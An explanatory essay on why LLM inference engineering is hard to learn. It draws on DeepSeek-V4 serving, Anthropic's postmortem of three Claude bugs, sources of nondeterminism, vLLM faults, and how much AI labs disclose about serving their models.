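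Outsiders can rarely afford to train two large models that differ only in their attention. Researchers at Writer could test changes to DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 because the weights were public, but both models already used sparse attention. The direct comparisons of training with dense and sparse attention at this scale therefore come from companies that had a sparse model to release.

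## Why is the skill hard to learn from books and papers?

An engineer who has read about the indexer bottleneck knows that choosing tokens can take longer than attending to them, but she still has to work out whether a particular slow server has that problem, which remedy suits its traffic, and whether the remedy has made the answers worse. Engineers mostly learn this on the job, in many cases because nobody has tried to write it down, and in others because practice takes more hardware than a learner can get.

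### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice and contact with others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for instance, but can't explain how. In an earlier book, Polanyi worked out the rule cyclists follow to keep their balance, which is to steer into a fall along a curve that depends on their speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and memorising it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

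The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in the early 1970s, when he studied British groups that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian laboratory had recently announced the laser and the design was in print, but none of the groups in his 1974 study got one working from written sources alone. The successful groups had all been in contact with people who had a working laser, and advice from someone who had never built one wasn't enough. For example, certain electrical leads had to be short, and some builders kept them short only because they were copying the layout of a working laser.

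Collins later pointed out that people also leave knowledge unwritten for ordinary reasons. They may want to keep it secret, assume that everyone already has it, or not realise that it matters, as with the leads. Much of the knowledge in inference engineering goes unwritten for these reasons. The work requires no bodily skill, and the code of a working system contains its settings, so anyone who copies the code also copies the important ones, even if the developers didn't know which those were. Judgement comes closest to what Polanyi meant, for example sensing that a number looks wrong or guessing which of twenty recent changes caused a problem.

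### Several fields at once

A single setting can involve several specialisms, as the cache block size for DeepSeek-V4 shows. The model's compressed layers merge either 4 or 128 tokens into each cache entry, so every block of cache memory the engine allocates has to hold a whole number of both kinds of entry. vLLM's published example command for the larger model sets the block size to 256 tokens, which gives 64 entries in the layers that merge 4 tokens and two in those that merge 128.

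*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) explains that the main cache entries, the indexer's keys and the half-finished groups waiting for compression also differ in size. vLLM sorts them into a few standard page sizes to avoid leaving unusable gaps in memory. An expert in memory management wouldn't know where the number 128 comes from, and the researcher who chose it might never have thought about page sizes.

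Number formats cause similar complications. The indexer in DeepSeek-V3.2 multiplies by a small matrix to compute its head weights, w(t,j). SGLang stored that matrix in 16 bits. DeepSeek then changed its own code to use 32 bits, and the SGLang contributor hlu1 (2025), in *[Deepseek V3.2] Change indexer weights_proj to fp32* made the same correction. But SGLang had been fusing this multiplication with the one that computes the indexer's keys, which stayed at 16 bits. The formats no longer matched, so SGLang had to give up the fusion.

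The skill is hard to learn because it draws on computer arithmetic, memory management and neural networks. Few people study all three, and a change in one can break something in another. None of the knowledge is tacit, since textbooks cover each field and an engineer who reads the code can follow both examples.

### Machines and traffic that learners don't have

Shan and colleagues work on InferenceX, a public benchmark of inference speed run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. When DeepSeek-V4 came out in April 2026, the firm's GB300 cluster was out of service. SemiAnalysis could test the model on that hardware only because the cloud company CoreWeave found two spare racks, with 144 GPUs in total.

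The tests led to choices that nobody could have tried on one GPU. The launch-day set-up mostly spread the experts over eight GPUs and used one or two prefill workers. By 20 May, the set-up spread them over 16 GPUs and used four to twelve prefill workers for each decode worker. A learner can read about both set-ups, but finding the second required testing on the racks.

Larger installations bring problems of a different sort. Kiely writes that beyond a few hundred GPUs, engineers have trouble getting enough capacity and begin renting from several cloud providers. Some clusters then run short while others have machines to spare. A company called Upbound had a more mundane experience when it began running its own models. According to Modelplane's *An Open Field Guide to Inference Engineering*, vLLM and the scheduling worked, and the team's time went into encryption, user identity, timeouts,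 storage and monitoring. (Upbound also makes Modelplane, a tool for running models, so the example suits its business.)

Performance on real traffic can also differ from a benchmark result. Shan and colleagues give the example of speculative decoding in which the large model accepts two of three drafted tokens in a test but only 1.5 with a customer's requests. Since the large model adds one token of its own, output falls from 3 to 2.5 tokens per step, or by 17 per cent, and the customer may think the installation is faulty. Huawei avoids this confusion by publishing the time per decode step, so users can calculate speed from their own acceptance figures.

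This kind of knowledge is expensive to acquire, but once somebody has paid for it, it often fits in a configuration file.

### What the manuals leave out

Some facts about chips are public but very hard to find. The switches that connect Nvidia's GPUs can add up numbers as they pass through, and an engineer who wants reproducible results needs to know whether the switches always add in the same order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that the order is fixed on Blackwell chips, and on Hopper chips with version 12.8 or later of Nvidia's CUDA software. Its source is a comment in the issue tracker of Nvidia's communication library, and it remarks that information about many things is found in this way.

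An engineer can find that comment in minutes, but won't think to look for it without knowing that the order of addition matters. Experienced colleagues help most here because they know which questions to ask.

### Knowledge that expires

On the day DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out, AMD's MI355X chip ran it at only one or two tokens per second for each user. Within 26 days AMD's engineers had raised throughput more than a hundredfold, according to Shan and colleagues. Nearly all the gain came from replacing generic fallback code with purpose-written kernels, and part of it from using 4-bit instead of 8-bit weights. Conclusions drawn from testing the chip in April would have been badly wrong by the end of May. Nvidia's B200 worked properly from the start, but software changes still improved its output per megawatt by about 1.7 times in six weeks.

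Techniques can also disappear. DeepSeek-V4 came with a built-in module that drafts tokens for speculative decoding, and SGLang supported it three days after the launch. DeepSeek dropped the module in V4.1, and vLLM's recipe for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists a different method, DSpark, as the only one that works with the new model.

Rules of thumb go out of date in the same way. ByteByteGo's *A Guide to AI Inference Engineering*, a primer from a newsletter for software engineers, explains that most operators keep attention at full precision because small errors there build up over a long answer. But DeepSeek released V4-Pro with 8-bit attention weights. Kiely finished his book in January 2026, three months before V4. He expects the details to change and the principles to last for years, and so far that seems right for ideas such as the split between prefill and decode. The recipes and measured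 speeds go out of date, but engineers can get newer ones from the serving engines' code.

### Anthropic's three bugs

Inference software can produce wrong numbers without crashing, which leaves engineers with no obvious place to start looking, and the language model will often still write fluent text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company spent weeks finding three such faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

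The first fault began on 5 August 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one misrouted message. The routing was "sticky": a user's follow-up questions tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault affected some customers badly while others noticed nothing.

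The second fault came from a wrong setting applied to Google TPU servers on 25 August. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

The third fault went back further, to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token in cases where it should always have picked it. They added a workaround. The underlying cause was that the model computed probabilities in 16-bit precision, but the compiler was allowed to convert some operations to 32-bit to save time, so two steps could produce different results for which token was most probable.

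In a simplified example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4000, which becomes about 0.4004 when rounded to the 16-bit format. If one step records the rounded value as the highest probability, and another keeps only tokens whose 32-bit probability reaches that value, the second step discards the most likely token because 0.4000 is less than 0.4004.

In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote this code to fix the precision problem properly and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. This exposed another bug that the workaround had hidden since December. Anthropic had been using an approximate top-k operation to find the most probable tokens quickly. Such an operation may miss some unlikely tokens but should never miss the most likely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results.

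The bug was hard to pin down because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected Opus 3. The engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reverted the code there as well. They then switched to exact top-k, which they had avoided because it used to be too slow. When they checked, they found it was now only slightly slower.

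Anthropic's usual tests had missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small faults are also hard to distinguish from statistical noise. On a test of 1,000 questions where a model normally scores 80 per cent, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. If 0.8 per cent of the questions went to the wrong servers, the score would fall by at most 0.8 points, even if all those answers were wrong. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so complaints from users were essential.

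The December workaround, like the short leads in Collins's lasers, prevented a problem that nobody knew about, so nobody could have written down why it had to stay. The engineers would not have found this bug in a textbook, though the general lesson is easy enough to teach. Anthropic has since built tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

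### Eighty answers to one question

Horace He and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off so that the model always picked the most probable token. They expected 1,000 identical answers but got 80 different ones. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

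Many engineers blamed this on rounding and on the GPU's many cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Rounding is involved, because it can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each addition gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

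But the result changed because of the batch size, not the cores. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. When he multiplied one row by a matrix on its own, though, the answer differed from the one for the same row in a large batch.

Kernels are designed to keep all the cores busy, so the order in which they add numbers can change with the batch size. When the batch is large, each core computes whole sums by itself. If the batch is too small to occupy every core this way, the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end. Adding the numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Even a tiny difference can change a token when two candidates are nearly tied, and every later token depends on that one. Because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, one user's answer can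 depend on everyone else's traffic.

The remedy is to use the same order of addition for every batch size. In attention, for example, a kernel dividing a cache of 1,000 tokens among four cores would normally cut it into four pieces of 250, and into a different number of pieces when the load changes. The team's version always cuts pieces of 256 tokens, leaving one of 232 at the end. With kernels like this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. However, these kernels are slower. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the time for 1,000 short answers rose from 26 to 42 seconds, though the team had not put much effort into optimising its kernels.

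Variation in a model's output matters more to engineers than to readers, who would hardly care whether it says Feynman was born in Queens or in New York City. Because of this variation, engineers can't check a new kernel by seeing whether the output has stayed the same. They have to decide how much difference to tolerate, and He warns against just raising the tolerance when a test fails. Telling harmless rounding from a real fault takes judgement that is difficult to teach. When output is exactly reproducible, any difference is a fault, so engineers need much less judgement.

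Small differences can also spoil training. In reinforcement learning, an inference engine generates answers and separate training software uses them to improve the model. If the two round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In one of the team's experiments, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch, but training went smoothly when the two programs matched exactly. DeepSeek later wrote kernels for V4 that add numbers in a fixed order, partly to keep its training stable.

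### A crash in vLLM, and some quieter faults

Desigeek's *Serving at scale* is the last part of a tutorial series that explains inference through one bug in vLLM's support for DeepSeek-V4. The bug concerned data types, the formats used to store numbers. Data types vary even within the V4 family. According to comments in vLLM's code for *DeepSeek-V4*, versions with 4-bit experts store certain scales in an 8-bit format, while versions with 8-bit experts store them in 32 bits.

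The engineer was following vLLM's recommended recipe for Nvidia's H200 chips, which gives each GPU a full copy of the attention weights and splits the experts across the GPUs. With this layout, vLLM used a fused routine to pick each token's experts. Before accepting requests, vLLM does a trial run to measure how much memory the model needs. The fused routine failed during that run because of the data type, so the server never started.

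vLLM has an option to skip its usual compilation and run operations one at a time, which avoids many faults. It did not help here because the fault was in a routine already compiled from C++. Splitting every weight matrix across eight GPUs avoided the fault because that layout used older code, but it meant giving up the arrangement recommended for high throughput. A patch eventually fixed the routine.

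As faults go, this was a considerate one. It stopped the server before anyone received a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4 also had faults that didn't.

One was in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. A kernel in that engine could only handle lists of 4,096 numbers per token, the size V4-Flash uses, and a check rejected anything else. V4-Pro uses 7,168. Shan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's engineers removed the check instead of adding support for the larger size. For more than a week, the engine ran V4-Pro on its default settings without an error message while corrupting the model's internal numbers. SemiAnalysis found the cause on the ninth day after the model's release and wrote the fix, which took a few more days to get approved.

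The inference provider Fireworks found a subtler fault on several companies' servers in the first 48 hours. V4-Pro's reasoning started sensibly, then drifted into stray digits, broken tokens and fragments that looked like file names. In one example the model still gave the right answer, 9, so a benchmark that marked only final answers would have scored it as correct. In a longer task, an AI agent could pass the damaged reasoning on to its next step. Fireworks delayed its own launch until the problem was gone. Its post is partly an advertisement for that decision, but Fireworks also uses it to thank two other companies for spotting the fault first.

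Hobbyists ran into the same kind of trouble. In *DeepSeekV4-Flash hybrid quant, 1x DGX Spark*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a contributor describes fitting a compressed V4-Flash onto a single desktop machine. When one step of loading the model failed, vLLM set some of the missing weights to 1 without warning. The model still wrote plausible English, but the output was worse than it should have been.

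### What a learner can use now

There is also quite a strong case that the skill is not so hard to learn. Shan and colleagues found that most of the vLLM and SGLang recipes for newer Nvidia chips worked on the day DeepSeek-V4 came out. Unlike Collins's physicists, who couldn't download a working laser, a competent software engineer can download a working inference system, run it, read the code and change one thing at a time. AI coding tools make this easier. Kiely says newcomers can become experts quickly, and Modelplane says many skills, such as planning capacity and balancing load, carry over from running ordinary online services.

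*How To Scale Your Model*, written mostly by engineers at Google DeepMind, is one of the best sources on the theory. It teaches readers to estimate how fast a model could run on given hardware, with worked examples and exercises. It mainly covers TPUs but has a chapter on GPUs. Someone who finishes it will be able to work out, for example, that a server should produce 3,000 tokens per second, but may still struggle to find out why it produces only 900.

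Kiely's *Inference Engineering* is closer to the daily work. He draws on interviews with dozens of his colleagues at Baseten, a company that sells inference, so the book is partly an attempt to write down what they learned by practice. It covers choosing a model, hardware, software, optimisation techniques and running a service, as well as speech, images and video. The hardware chapter concentrates on Nvidia and surveys other chips briefly.

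Shorter guides explain each technique clearly but can make combining them look too easy. Desigeek estimates that 4-bit weights, speculative decoding and separate machines for prefill and decode can each double the speed, and multiplies these gains to get an eightfold speedup. But separating prefill from decode helps only when there is a lot of traffic, and speculative decoding often adds little speed at the large batch sizes that heavy traffic brings. A provider might get both gains with the right workload, but shouldn't count on it.

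The serving engines may be the best teaching material. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) explains how SGLang's developers supported the model's new attention design and 4-bit experts for both inference and training. The vLLM blog compares ways to compress the KV cache and covers where 4-bit versions help, where they reduce accuracy and why 8 bits remains the default. That is close to what a senior engineer would tell a junior one. vLLM's recipe for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash includes a warning that a working model can look broken if the token budget is too small for it to reason before answering. However, these pages tend to present the finished choice, and a reader has to search old code changes and bug reports to find out what failed along the way.

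Learners can practise writing kernels through public courses and competitions. Stanford's CS336, whose materials are online, has students build a language model from scratch and write their own version of FlashAttention. GPU MODE, an online community, publishes lectures on GPU programming and runs competitions to write the fastest kernel. Both give quick feedback, because learners can test whether a kernel is correct and measure its speed. Neither can give practice in serving a thousand users who expect fast responses, or in finding a fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests.

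### How many people can do it?

Nobody has good figures for how many people do this work. Kiely estimates that there were "perhaps a few hundred" inference engineers when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, mostly at AI labs and large technology companies. He doesn't explain how he reached this number, and his employer benefits if the skill seems rare. ByteByteGo also says the work was almost entirely confined to leading labs until a few years ago, but it gives several of the same figures as Kiely's book, so it may not be an independent source.

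The small number may also have had little to do with difficulty. In 2022 few companies outside that group had a large language model to serve, so few people had a reason to learn. Kiely now counts more than two million open models on Hugging Face, and any company that runs a popular one has a reason to learn the skill.

Job adverts are a poor guide to current demand. Modelplane cites a count by the writer Chris Zeoli, who found about 58 open inference roles on public careers boards in August 2026. He also found no settled job title, so the count probably misses jobs advertised for performance engineers, kernel engineers or software engineers. Pay is also hard to measure, because salaries advertised under those titles cover other work too.

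Investment and hiring are indirect evidence that the skill is valuable. The teams behind vLLM and SGLang have founded companies, Inferact and RadixArk, and Shan and colleagues report that each has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. These sums reflect what investors hope the companies will earn, and are weak evidence of an ordinary engineer's salary. SemiAnalysis is also hiring, and asks applicants for three bullet points that demonstrate their engineering ability and, if possible, links to their code.

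## How much of the knowledge is published, and what is kept back?

Anyone can read how the main inference techniques work and download working code for most of them. Companies publish much less about what happens when they run these techniques for millions of customers. The table sorts the knowledge into seven kinds.

| Kind of knowledge | Who publishes it | What a reader could rebuild | What is missing |
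|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Universities, chip makers, many AI labs | Estimates of speed and cost for any model of known design | Very little |
| Model designs | Developers of open-weight models | The model's structure, and usually the model itself | Sizes and attention designs of closed models; the reasons for many choices |
| Kernel code | DeepSeek, Nvidia, university groups, volunteers | Fast kernels for common chips | Closed labs' own kernels |
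| Serving engines | The vLLM and SGLang projects, Nvidia | A working service | Closed labs' scheduling and routing software |
| Production settings and traffic data | DeepSeek, Ant Group and the engines' developers, in part | A similar installation, tuned on artificial traffic | Real request lengths, how often each expert is in use, acceptance rates for drafted tokens |
| Failed experiments | Very few developers | Hardly anything, though a reader can avoid some dead ends | Most negative results |
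| Costs | DeepSeek, for one day in 2025; benchmark firms, for open models | The cost of serving an open model on rented chips | Closed labs' cost per token and how busy their chips are |

Many of these publishers gain from publishing. Nvidia sells more chips if open models run well on them, and a developer of open-weight models gets free engineering work when others make its models faster. No one gains in the same way from publishing traffic data, so it tends to stay private even when it contains no important secrets.

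The published principles are good enough for an outsider to check a company's claims. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied simple formulas to DeepSeek-V3 and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours of training, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek had reported. The predicted training cost was much less accurate, at $2.9 million against $5.6 million, mainly because the formulas used a lower price for computing. The paper also found DeepSeek's reported inference costs roughly consistent with its formulas.

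Failed experiments are the least published part of this knowledge. Technical reports mostly describe the version that worked, with rare exceptions such as MiniMax's account of linear attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, for example, doesn't report whether the developers ever tried letting the indexer's loss affect the main model. Anyone who wants to vary the design may have to repeat an experiment that the developers already ran.

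### DeepSeek's week of releases

DeepSeek has published more than any other large provider about how it serves its models. It released code from its online service on each of five days in the last week of February 2025, and Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025) lists the five releases. Three of them are FlashMLA, DeepEP and DeepGEMM. FlashMLA is a decode kernel for DeepSeek's compressed KV cache. DeepEP moves tokens between the chips that hold different experts. DeepGEMM multiplies 8-bit matrices, and its core is about 300 lines long.

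The fourth release contained a scheduling method for training, a program that assigns experts to GPUs, and recordings of how computation and communication overlap in DeepSeek's system. The fifth was a file system for fast solid-state disks. DeepSeek uses it for training data and stored KV caches, among other things.

On the sixth day DeepSeek described the whole serving system. A decode unit had 144 GPUs, each holding two experts and a copy of the shared one. That makes 288 places for 256 experts, and DeepSeek filled the other 32 with duplicates to spread the load. Two months earlier, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* had given 320 GPUs as the smallest decode unit, so even a very open company's published settings can go out of date quickly.

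The account also gives figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time. The service read 608 billion input tokens, found 56.3 per cent of them in its cache on disk, and wrote 168 billion output tokens. On average it used 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s, which are versions of the H100 with slower links between chips. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) calls this "an exceedingly rare look under the hood of an AI firm".

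Most of the press coverage was about a profit margin of 545 per cent, which DeepSeek calculated like this:

> Cost = 226.75 servers × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

> Revenue = 342 billion cached input tokens at $0.14 per million + 266 billion other input tokens at $0.55 + 168 billion output tokens at $2.19 = about $562,000

The profit is the difference, about $475,000, or 545 per cent of the cost. Businesses more often divide profit by revenue, which gives 85 per cent.

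DeepSeek never earned this revenue. The figure assumes that every token was billed at the price of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, but many requests went to the cheaper V3, use through the website and app was free, and prices were discounted at night. The cost figure assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and leaves out salaries, research and training. DeepSeek needed to collect only 15 per cent of the theoretical revenue to cover the rental cost, but it didn't say how much it collected, so the disclosure is much better evidence of what the service cost to run than of what it earned.

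Readers can use these figures to work out details that DeepSeek did not state. DeepSeek reports that a server averaged 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill, including cached tokens, or 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. At those speeds, the day's traffic needed about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, and their sum almost exactly matches the reported average number of servers in use. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a decode server was generating about 700 answers at once and a 144-GPU unit about 12,700. The figure for the unit is of the same order of magnitude as the 8,900 that Pope's formula gives for a newer cabinet.

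### Rebuilding the system from outside

The developers of SGLang tested this material by rebuilding the system on 96 H100s with DeepSeek's code and their own engine. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that their prefill speed came within 5.6 per cent of DeepSeek's recorded performance and their decode speed within 6.6 per cent.

Both results depend on simulating something that DeepSeek hadn't published. Some experts are used more than others, and the other GPUs have to wait for the busiest one. The team didn't know how requests from DeepSeek's users were distributed across the experts, so it assumed a perfectly even load for the prefill comparison. For decode, it simulated speculative decoding by doubling the batch, halving the cache length and inserting dummy kernels to slow attention to the speed in DeepSeek's recordings.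 It assumed that 70 per cent of drafted tokens would be accepted.

The design itself also had a smaller gap. DeepSeek had explained how to split a batch in two, so that the GPUs calculate for one half while they send data for the other. In prefill, however, one of the communication calls makes the server's main processor wait. If the program issues that call before giving the GPU other work, the GPU waits too, and the time saved by overlapping the two is lost. SGLang's developers worked out the right order themselves.

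SGLang's rebuilt system processed about 50,000 prompt tokens per second per server, while DeepSeek's live service averaged about 32,000, not counting cached tokens. That doesn't necessarily make SGLang's version better, since it ran on chips with faster links and was tested on steady traffic, whereas real users send prompts of varying lengths at all hours.

Other engineers have since published more of what was missing. NVIDIA published step-by-step instructions for reproducing the SGLang system, *Running DeepSeek-R1 Disaggregated with WideEP on H100s*, but following them requires 104 GPUs. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes how Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, serves DeepSeek-R1 on H20s, weaker chips that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. Each server processes 16,500 input tokens and generates 5,700 output tokens per second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72*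 (2026) covers prompts of 128,000 tokens on newer hardware and reports up to 226 tokens per second per GPU, 1.53 times as many as on the GB200.

Competitors can also use the figures as a target. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) sets out DeepSeek's layout and speeds and calls them valuable references for running the same models on Huawei's chips.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

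The three large American developers publish long documents about their leading models, but very little of the content concerns inference. OpenAI set the pattern in 2023 with its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which withheld details of the model's size, architecture and hardware, citing competition and safety. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that OpenAI hadn't published the architecture of its reasoning models o1 and o3 either. The GPT-5 system card (August 2025) explains that a router sends each request to a faster or a more thorough model, but doesn't give either model's size.

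Anthropic's 2025 system cards for its Claude 4 models contain more than a hundred pages on tests of ability and safety but don't describe the attention design. Google discloses slightly more. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes the model as a sparse mixture of experts trained on TPUs, but doesn't give the number of experts or parameters.

Pope's lecture suggests that outsiders still lacked these numbers in 2026. When he needed the number of active parameters in a leading model, he asked Patel for the latest rumours and then settled on about 100 billion. Pope designs chips for such models, so he would probably have known if the figure were public.

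Closed labs do sometimes reveal more. In its postmortem of three bugs, Anthropic described details such as the approximate top-k operation on TPUs, and said it doesn't usually share so much about its infrastructure. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, but it didn't give the length of a typical prompt or answer, so outsiders can't work out the energy used per token.

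OpenAI's most useful disclosure for inference engineers is gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since 2019, as Palazzolo notes in *OpenAI's Secret Strategy for Its Open Models*. According to OpenAI's model card, the larger one has 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active, and most of its weights are stored in about 4 bits each. It has 36 layers, half of which attend only to a window of 128 tokens. Each layer produces eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 64 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the 18 layers with full attention therefore store 37 kilobytes per token, about half as much as DeepSeek-V3.

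All the techniques in the model OpenAI released were already public, including grouped-query attention, sliding windows, a mixture of experts and a learned number in the softmax denominator, like the one DeepSeek later used in V4. This is some evidence that OpenAI had no unusual design to hide. But OpenAI chose what to release, and may well have left its newest ideas out of a model that competitors could examine.

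### Limits on publication

Google's researchers invented and published much of what inference engineers now use, including the transformer (the basic design of today's language models) and multi-query attention. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, that Google DeepMind had become more restrictive about publishing research. Current and former researchers described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and said authors often had to persuade several staff before they could publish. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

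These accounts come from staff, not a published policy, and they don't show how many inference papers the company has delayed or stopped. A six-month embargo matters most for tuned recipes, which may be obsolete by the time they appear.

Secrecy can also apply inside a company. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former employee describes the company as very secretive and says he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. He blames intense outside attention, since news stories often broke before the company had announced anything to its own staff.

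*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compares academic and industrial authors across about 9,250 AI papers with linked code, and finds that their practices differ greatly. Academics tend to treat code as a means to a paper, while for industrial researchers the code itself can bring reputation and money. Mixed teams behaved more like companies, and their papers and code were more successful than those of purely academic teams. Research on how companies publish can't measure what they hold back.

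This helps explain why so much inference knowledge is published as code rather than as papers. However, Houssard's sample covers fields such as computer vision and language processing, not serving systems. It also includes only work published with code, so a company that published one paper and suppressed nine would look the same as a company that had only one to publish.

### Working backwards from prices

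Closed labs have to publish their prices, and Pope used these to estimate how much KV cache Google's Gemini reads per token. Patel had told him that Gemini 3.1 costs 50 per cent more for requests above 200,000 tokens. Pope reasoned that, as the context grows, the cost of a decode step stays flat until reading the caches takes longer than calculating, and then rises. He guessed that Google put its price increase near that point.

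If the batch is large enough to make the time for reading the weights negligible, the two times are equal when

> batch × context length × KV bytes per token ÷ memory bandwidth = batch × active parameters ÷ calculations per second

The batch cancels out, which leaves

> KV bytes per token = active parameters ÷ (context length × calculations per byte fetched)

Pope used 100 billion active parameters, 200,000 tokens and 300 calculations per byte, counting a multiplication and an addition together as one calculation. These values give 1,667 bytes.

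Pope then checked whether a real model could work with a cache that small. If all the layers with long-range attention share one cache, and it stores eight keys and eight values per token, each with 128 numbers, then a token takes 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, or about 2 kilobytes at one byte per number. Pope called his estimate plausible, "if maybe a little bit small". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses even less, at 890 bytes per token.

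The estimate changes a lot with its inputs, as the table shows. Each row changes one of Pope's assumptions and keeps the others.

| Changed assumption | KV bytes per token |
|---|---|
| None | 1,667 |
| 50 billion active parameters | 833 |
| 200 billion active parameters | 3,333 |
| Memory becomes the limit at 100,000 tokens | 3,333 |
| GB300 chips calculating in 4 bits | 533 |
| TPU v5e chips calculating in 16 bits | 4,167 |

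Sparse attention could make the estimate much less accurate, as Pope recognised. The formula gives the bytes a model reads, not the bytes it stores. DeepSeek-V3.2 stores about 70,000 bytes per token, but its main attention reads only 2,048 tokens per step. With a context of 200,000 tokens, that is 717 bytes per token of context, plus whatever the indexer reads. An outsider who took this for the size of the cache per token would underestimate it by a factor of about a hundred.

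The weakest assumption is that the price step has much to do with the hardware. Simon Willison, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview pricing*, recorded the 2025 prices of an earlier Gemini model. Above 200,000 tokens, the output price rose from $10 to $15 per million, but the input price doubled from $1.25 to $2.50. On Pope's account, input should barely get more expensive, because prefill spreads each cache read over many tokens and he treats the computation per token as constant. Either attention computation adds more to the cost than he allows, or the prices don't follow the costs closely.

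Willison also recorded Anthropic's prices for Claude Sonnet 4. They rose at 200,000 tokens too, and by the same proportions, from $3 to $6 for input and from $15 to $22.50 for output. Two companies with different models would be unlikely to reach the same crossover point independently. More probably, one copied the other or both chose a round number. Both prices for an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, doubled at 128,000 tokens.

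The size of the surcharge doesn't fit well either. If memory becomes the limit at 200,000 tokens, an output token costs 50 per cent more at 300,000 and five times as much at a million, but the surcharge is the same for both. Either Google's margin must absorb the difference, or it gets so few very long requests that the difference doesn't matter.

Pope would reply that competition forces companies to price close to their costs. DeepSeek's disclosure is a counterexample, since R1's list prices were more than six times the rental cost of the chips. Pope's method can still rule things out. If Gemini read 516 kilobytes per token, as LLaMA-3.1 405B does, memory would become the limit at about 650 tokens on his assumptions, and a flat price up to 200,000 tokens would be hard to explain.

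Pope and Patel applied the same approach to the price of storing a prompt's cache. Patel found one price for keeping the cache five minutes and another for keeping it an hour, and first guessed that the provider used the GPU's own memory for the shorter period and ordinary computer memory for the longer one. Pope proposed comparing the cost of holding the data, which takes up a share of a device's capacity, with the cost of retrieving it, which takes up some of the device's bandwidth. The two costs are equal when the holding time equals the time needed to read the whole device once.

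By his rough figures, that takes about 20 milliseconds for a GPU's memory, 1 to 10 seconds for ordinary memory, a minute for flash storage and an hour for a spinning disk. He concluded that the provider probably used flash and spinning disks, though the use of such an old technology surprised him. DeepSeek keeps caches on solid-state disks, so his guess about flash is reasonable. But a product manager might also choose five minutes and one hour because customers find them easy to understand.

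### How much secret sauce is left?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that AI companies have few important technical secrets. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, he says that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, although their developers have less computing power and worse data. He argues that the gap should be bigger if the closed labs also had much better algorithms.

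Shlegeris estimates that an insider's private information is worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and says the company staff he asked gave similar answers. He was asking what would help him make AI go well, and for that purpose he ranks architecture and algorithms as the least important kind of inside knowledge. His estimate therefore doesn't measure how much inference secrets are worth to a company. A kernel that halved the cost of serving Claude would barely affect it, however valuable the kernel was to Anthropic.

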